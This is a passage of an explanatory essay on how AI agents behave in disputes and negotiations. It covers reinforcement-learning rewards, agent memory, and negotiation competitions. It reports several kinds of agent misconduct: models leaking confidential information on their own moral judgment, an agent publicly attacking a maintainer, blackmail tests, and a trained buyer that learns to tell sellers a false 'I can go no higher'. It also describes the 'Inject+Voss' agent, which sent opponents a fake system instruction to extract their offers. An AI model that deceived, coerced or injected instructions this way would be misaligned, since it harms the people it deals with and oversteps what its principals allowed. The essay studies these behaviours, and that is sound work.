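The attack on the maintainer looks most like a tactic, since the agent wanted something from him and chose the widest possible audience. The other two cases look more like moral judgements, because the agents had nothing obvious to gain and told people who could act on the information. But motives can be mixed. The agent that attacked the maintainer also presented its complaint as a stand against prejudice, and human campaigners often sincerely believe in causes that serve their own interests.

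Developers have mostly told models not to act alone on their moral judgments. The version of OpenAI's Model Spec that Lynch and colleagues quote prohibits a model from acting as an enforcer of law or morality, and gives whistleblowing as an example. Under Claude's constitution, the model may object openly but should prefer the most cautious option, such as raising concerns or declining to continue. By either standard, the agent should have refused to help Marcus and taken no further action, although his investors might then never have found out.

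Making models less hostile may not make them less likely to disclose confidential information. Anthropic reports that Claude models since Haiku 4.5 have avoided blackmail in its tests, yet Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 each disclosed confidential information at least once. Blackmail requires a model to put its own survival or goal above someone else's interests, whereas a model can disclose a fraud because it cares about the victims. Wu and Shi also found that models credited a whistleblower with more concern for others and less malice than people did. A model that judges whistleblowing so favourably may be less hesitant to do it, although nobody has tested whether models' judgements of others predict their own conduct.

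### Default strategies and what displaces them

When agents in these studies have no combative role or personal grievance, they most often do very little about the other party. Agents on MoltBook mostly ignored insults and complained about spam without confronting the spammers. In the staged offices, the model sent no secrets outside the company in 251 of 260 runs, and many of those runs included internal appeals. Avoiding a quarrel isn't always effective, since an agent that never reads the landlord's reply fails to recover the deposit.

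Part of this default comes from how people set up the agents, so a small change in the set-up can shift it. When MoltBook's checklist added the line "Do NOT post just because it's been a while", daily posts fell by almost half. General advice to upvote good posts had little effect until it became a step in the checklist. If disputes work the same way, an instruction to "be constructive" may help an agent less than a checklist step telling it to ask the other side for a reason before replying.

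Hostile openings appeared mainly where agents had a character to perform, as in the simulated Voat forum. Sustained anger appeared when researchers gave models a grievance and something to bargain for. Agents usually disclosed information outside the company because of a moral grievance, and such disclosure was common only in the test that told models to be bold. These patterns favour the situation view. But the agents also supplied details that nobody had asked for, such as Atlas's idea of working through Jenny, and these probably came from text about how people behave in such stories.

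The studies don't support a simple ranking of models from peaceful to hostile. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sounded the angriest in the buyer's dispute but never walked away, while Gemini 2.0 Flash sounded calmer and walked away in more than half of its disputes. Claude Opus 4.5 coached Jenny but made no outside disclosure in its 20 counted runs. Opus 4.7 made the most disclosures, yet in one run it refused to share its observations with Jenny, explaining that "I'd be using you". A developer who tested only for angry language would have missed Gemini's walking away, and one who tested only for leaks would have missed Opus 4.5's coaching.

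## What agents learn from the results of their own dealings

An agent's conduct can change with the results of its dealings, as well as with what it reads, such as a checklist or a character file. If an agent gets a refund after threatening a supplier, it has evidence that threats work, regardless of what it has read. Developers can train a model on such results, and an agent with a memory can use them after release. This experience might correct false beliefs that a model took from text, but it can also reinforce them.

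### Rewards and memory

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task many times, and a program or a person scores each attempt. Training makes the moves in an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative:

advantage = score of this attempt − average score of attempts at the same task

Suppose a tenant's agent attempts the same practice dispute four times. It asks again in two attempts, recovering £600 and £500, and threatens the landlord in the other two, recovering £900 and nothing. Subtracting the £500 average gives advantages of +100, 0, +400 and −500. The successful threat gets the largest boost, but if these averages held over thousands of attempts, training would favour requests, which average £550, over threats, which average £450. The advantage depends only on the score, so a lie is reinforced as much as a good argument that raises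 the score by the same amount.

Reinforcement learning can strengthen only the moves that a model already makes. In *From Passive Delegates to Strategic Negotiators*, Hua, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to train a small model to haggle over second-hand goods. Reinforcement learning alone failed because the model almost never opened with a low offer, and so never earned a reward for doing so. The researchers first had to train it on examples of such bargaining. An agent's strategies can therefore come from text even when rewards determine which ones it keeps.

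An agent can learn from memory without any change to the model. It writes notes about what it tried and what happened, and ordinary software shows it those notes next time. But each agent sees few disputes, so its notes can mislead it. Under the invented rates given earlier, quiet handling works 60% of the time and public shaming works 10%. If 1,000 agents each ask quietly once, 400 fail. If those 400 then shame their targets, 40 succeed, and those 40 agents will have notes showing that asking failed and shaming worked.

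More experience doesn't always correct the error. Suppose threats work 40% of the time and second requests work 60% of the time, but text has led an agent to expect 80% from threats and 30% from second requests. The agent starts with threats and lowers its estimate of them to 40%. That is still higher than 30%, so an agent that always picks the tactic it rates highest never tries a second request and can't learn that it works better. Reinforcement learning reduces this problem because the model picks some of its moves at random during training, but a deployed agent that relies on its notes may not do any such random exploration.

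### Learning to haggle

Bargaining over prices suits reinforcement learning because a program can score the outcome without anyone's opinion. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter model to buy 802 products listed on Amazon. The buyer had a secret budget, and the seller, an untrained copy of the same model, had a secret cost below which it couldn't sell. When a deal was possible, the buyer's reward was:

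reward = (budget − price) / (budget − seller's cost)

With a budget of $50 and a cost of $30, buying at $35 earned 0.75. Failed talks earned 0, and offering more than the budget earned −1.

In the first dozen rounds of training, the buyer learned to open with very low offers. Its offers then became so low that sellers kept walking away, and the average reward stopped rising. From about round 20, it opened a little higher and reached deals again. After round 30, it went back to lower openings, but now kept the seller talking by arguing and claiming to have reached its limit. About 90% of negotiations where a deal was possible then ended in one.

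One test product had a list price of $70, and the buyer's budget was $56. Before training, the model opened at $50 and went to $56 on its second turn. After training, it opened at $10, moved to $25 and then $30, and told the seller "I can go no higher". This was false, but the seller accepted $30. Feedback had corrected the kind of aggression that failed immediately, but it had also rewarded a bluff that the seller couldn't check.

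Liu and colleagues also tested the buyer on sellers that were not part of its training. These are the average rewards, with GPT-5.4 for comparison.

| Seller | Trained buyer | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Told to beg | 0.70 | 0.38 |
| Told to insult the buyer | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| Told to refuse nearly everything | 0.12 | 0.00 |

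The tactics transferred, since the trained buyer did better than GPT-5.4 against every seller. But they earned only about half as much from a stronger seller and very little from a stubborn one. Nobody tested them on people. A human seller offered $10 for a $70 product might end the conversation, or might laugh and make a counteroffer.

Hua and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters in six settings, including price haggling, job offers and meeting scheduling. In one of the two price-haggling settings, training increased how often the buyer opened below its own target from 3% to 78%. It also raised the model's score in the other haggling setting from 0.17 to 0.49. Training on meeting scheduling, however, lowered the haggling score from 0.32 to 0.17 and the job-offer score from 0.48 to 0.31. The model had apparently learned tactics for particular kinds of bargaining rather than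 general toughness, so an agent trained to haggle wouldn't necessarily become more combative when a software project rejected its code. The model's partners in these tests were also models, so it remains an open question whether the effects transfer to dealings with people.

Both groups trained for firmness because ordinary assistants gave in too easily. Hua and colleagues found that even leading models abandoned contested positions after limited resistance and revealed private information without being asked. The replacement view predicts this, although the models that Kwon and colleagues gave a grievance argued for longer than people did. Developers also have a commercial reason to make agents that give in easily tougher, since a customer who sends an agent to buy a car doesn't want it to pay the asking price.

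Low offers and bluffs are still very different from public shaming. The buyers could have threatened to post a bad review, but no one would have read it, so the threat could have affected the score only by frightening the seller.

### Warm and dominant agents

Vaccaro and colleagues tested a wider range of styles in a negotiation competition. People from more than 40 countries wrote instructions for AI negotiators. In the first round, 254 agents bargained over a used table. In the final round, 197 agents bargained over a used chair, a rental contract and an employment contract. Each finalist met every other finalist in both roles, such as landlord and tenant. The two rounds produced 180,098 negotiations.

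GPT-4.5 then scored each set of instructions from 0 to 100 for *warmth* (being friendly and showing empathy for the other side's needs) and *dominance* (being firm or forceful and pressing one's own interests). One of the researchers independently rated a fifth of the instructions and largely agreed with the model. An agent could score high on both, as "Therapist 2.0" did with 95 for warmth and 85 for dominance. "The Art of the Deal", which was instructed to lie, threaten and never show weakness, scored 0 for warmth and 100 for dominance.

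The next table multiplies the study's estimates by 50 to show the difference associated with a score 50 points higher. Agents earned points instead of dollars, averaging about 1,600 from the employment contract and 1,900 from the rental contract.

| What the agent gained | 50 points warmer | 50 points more dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Chair, all negotiations | +$3 | +$3 |
| Chair, completed deals only | No clear effect | +$4 |
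| Employment, all negotiations | +112 points | No clear effect |
| Employment, completed deals only | −33 points | +28 points |
| Rental, all negotiations | +226 points | No clear effect |
| Rental, completed deals only | −90 points | No clear effect |

Warm agents did better overall because they reached more deals, although they got slightly worse terms in them. Between 31% and 37% of the final-round negotiations ended without a deal, so avoiding failure mattered a lot. Dominant agents got better terms in completed deals over the chair and the employment contract. When failed negotiations were included, they kept most of their advantage on the chair but no longer had a clear one on the employment contract.

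After each negotiation, the agents rated how satisfied they were with it and with the other side. Warmer agents received better ratings, but this too was mainly because they reached deals more often. In the chair negotiations, agents with 50 more points of warmth received ratings about 0.25 higher, compared with an average rating of about 5. Among completed deals, the difference was only 0.01. Dominance had no clear effect on the ratings in the final round.

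Warmth and dominance together explained about 1% or less of the variation in what agents gained from individual negotiations. The designers also chose the styles themselves, so those who wrote warm instructions may have been better at writing instructions in general.

The extreme cases are easier to interpret. MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports that other agents routinely walked away from the agent "The Art of the Deal", so it struggled to gain much for itself. "Therapist 2.0" did well on every measure except speed, which the report doesn't mention. Its kindness was partly a tactic, since its instructions also told it to use what it learned from listening to get "every drop of value".

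Another agent, "Inject+Voss", sent its opponents a message that looked like a system instruction. The message told them to list their best offers and assured them that Inject+Voss wouldn't see the answer. The agent was among the best at gaining value, but its opponents' ratings put it in the bottom 12%. A person would probably have recognised the trick, so success against other agents can be a poor guide to what works on people.

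### The lesson the designers drew

Between the competition's two rounds, designers saw how their agents had performed and could rewrite the instructions. On average, the 157 designers who entered both rounds made their agents less warm and more dominant.

In the first round of table negotiations, 50 extra points of warmth went with a gain of about $6, and dominance had no clear effect. Walsh writes in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that many of the designers had assumed a ruthless agent would do best. Some may have kept that belief despite the results.

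They may also have looked mainly at completed deals, where the warmer agents got about $6 less. A designer who read only those deals would think that warmth costs money. This is a small example of success skew, and an agent that kept notes only on its completed deals could make the same mistake. More dominance helped a little in the chair exercise, but the loss of warmth was associated with lower gains in all three final exercises.

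In *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, Vaccaro and Curhan (2026) propose a cleaner method, in which researchers assign the styles themselves. They would give an agent target scores, such as 50 for warmth and 50 for dominance, check its behaviour with questionnaires and human ratings, and pair it with opponents that have every other combination of scores. Because designers would no longer choose the styles, differences in designers' skill couldn't explain the results. The paper is a research plan and reports no new findings. Vaccaro and Curhan also warn that moving from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as moving from 70 to 80, and that the same settings may produce different behaviour in different models.

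The best combination of warmth and dominance probably depends on how badly each side needs a deal. Vaccaro and Curhan cite research by Sinaceur and Tiedens in which angry negotiators won concessions only from people with poor alternatives. Curhan told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has little choice but to stay. A landlord who holds the deposit can let the talks fail and keep the money, so warmth and dominance may both fail to persuade him unless the tenant can also go to a tribunal.

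### A threat that pays only once

Every negotiation in the competition was a single encounter, so no opponent could act on a grudge in a later one. Vaccaro and Curhan ask whether dominance wins early gains that shrink as the other side becomes resentful. They cite research on people in which a good impression from one negotiation predicted better results in the next.

In an invented case, a tenant's agent handles a series of £100 repair claims against the same landlord and can either ask politely or threaten to post his name online. After the first threat, the landlord stops trusting the tenant and disputes every claim. These are the average amounts he pays:

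| Agent's move | Landlord still trusts the tenant | After a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | £60 | £20 |
| Threaten | £80 | £30 |

Suppose training treats each claim as a separate exercise, and the agent initially asks and threatens equally often. With a trusting landlord, the average reward is £70, so threats have an advantage of +10 and requests −10. With a distrustful one, the average is £25, so threats have an advantage of +5 and requests −5. Training therefore makes threats more likely in both situations. Every reward is accurate, but none includes the effect of a threat on later claims.

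Now suppose the reward is the total for the whole tenancy, and that after each claim there is a 90% chance of another, so a tenancy averages ten claims.

ask every time: 60 / (1 − 0.9) = £600

threaten every time: 80 + 0.9 × 30 / (1 − 0.9) = £350

The first threat gains the agent £20 but loses it £270 in later claims. An agent rewarded for the whole tenancy therefore learns to ask a trusting landlord rather than threaten him. With these payments, a threat would be worthwhile only if the chance of another claim were below 40%.

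If a landlord is already hostile and nothing can restore his trust, threats remain the better choice even over a whole tenancy, worth £300 against £200 for polite requests. But if each polite request had a one-in-five chance of restoring his trust, asking politely would be worth about £457. The agent would have to ask several times, at a loss, before it could learn this.

Memory can make the short-sighted lesson worse. An agent that notes only the tactic and the amount will record £80 for its first threat. Later it will record about £20 when it asks and £30 when it threatens. Threats look better throughout its notes, which don't link the smaller payments to the threat that caused them.

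In the example, the tenant has no reason to go easy on her landlord over the deposit, because she is moving out and this is usually their last dispute. But the same model may represent thousands of tenants. If landlords learn that it always threatens at the end of a tenancy, they may distrust every tenant who uses it, which would hurt people whose disputes aren't counted in this tenant's reward.

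Rewarding whole relationships also takes more computation. A developer has to simulate ten disputes to get one score, and can't tell from that score which of the ten decisions raised or lowered it. Hua et al. and Liu et al. understandably scored single negotiations, so their experiments can't show what an agent would learn from an opponent who remembers earlier dealings.

### Easy opponents and firm graders

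A practice opponent that gives in too easily can make pressure look more effective than it is. If a threat recovers £80 from a model playing a landlord but only £40 from a real one, and a request recovers £60 from either, training against the model will favour threats. In real use, each threat will then recover £20 less than a request would have. Liu and colleagues found that their buyer's rewards dropped sharply when it faced tougher sellers than the one it had trained against, though they didn't compare it with a gentler buyer.

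There is some evidence that models are easier to deal with than people. Vaccaro and Curhan describe a study by Qian and others in which groups of people and groups of models achieved similar total gains from bargaining. The models made cautious proposals that were usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. An agent trained only with models may therefore get too little practice at handling refusal.

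Using models as opponents may also bring the overrepresentation of conflict in web text back into training. A model trained on many stories in which a company gives in after a public accusation may give in when it plays the company. The agent then earns a reward for accusing it, and the agent's developers see what looks like independent evidence that accusations work. Nobody seems to have tested this. A simple test would compare how often model landlords and human landlords give in to the same messages.

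Graders can introduce a different error. Many disputes have no price to measure, so a developer may ask people or another model to read the transcript and score it. Suppose the score is the share of the money recovered, plus 0.3 if the agent stands firm. A polite request that recovers 60% scores 0.6. A threat that recovers 40% scores 0.7, so training favours the threat even though it recovers less. Graders who reward courtesy can instead teach an agent to give up valid claims to keep the conversation pleasant.

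Developers can change these incentives. Training can also discourage a hostile tactic, as Anthropic's revised safety training did, at least in its blackmail tests. In some bargaining settings, Hua and colleagues used a reward that rises more and more slowly above a reference point based on a fair agreement. If that point is half of the available value, increasing an agent's share from 50% to 70% adds 0.27 to the reward, while increasing it from 70% to 90% adds 0.18.

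Another option is to reward the agent partly for how the other side rates the negotiation. The competition included such ratings in its rankings, which is why "Inject+Voss" fell behind despite its gains. When Vaccaro and colleagues compared model ratings with those of 228 people who had taken part in negotiations, the correlation was 0.58, so the model ratings accounted for about a third of the variation in the human ones. An agent trained to raise model ratings could therefore learn to please a model in ways that would leave a real landlord unmoved or annoyed.
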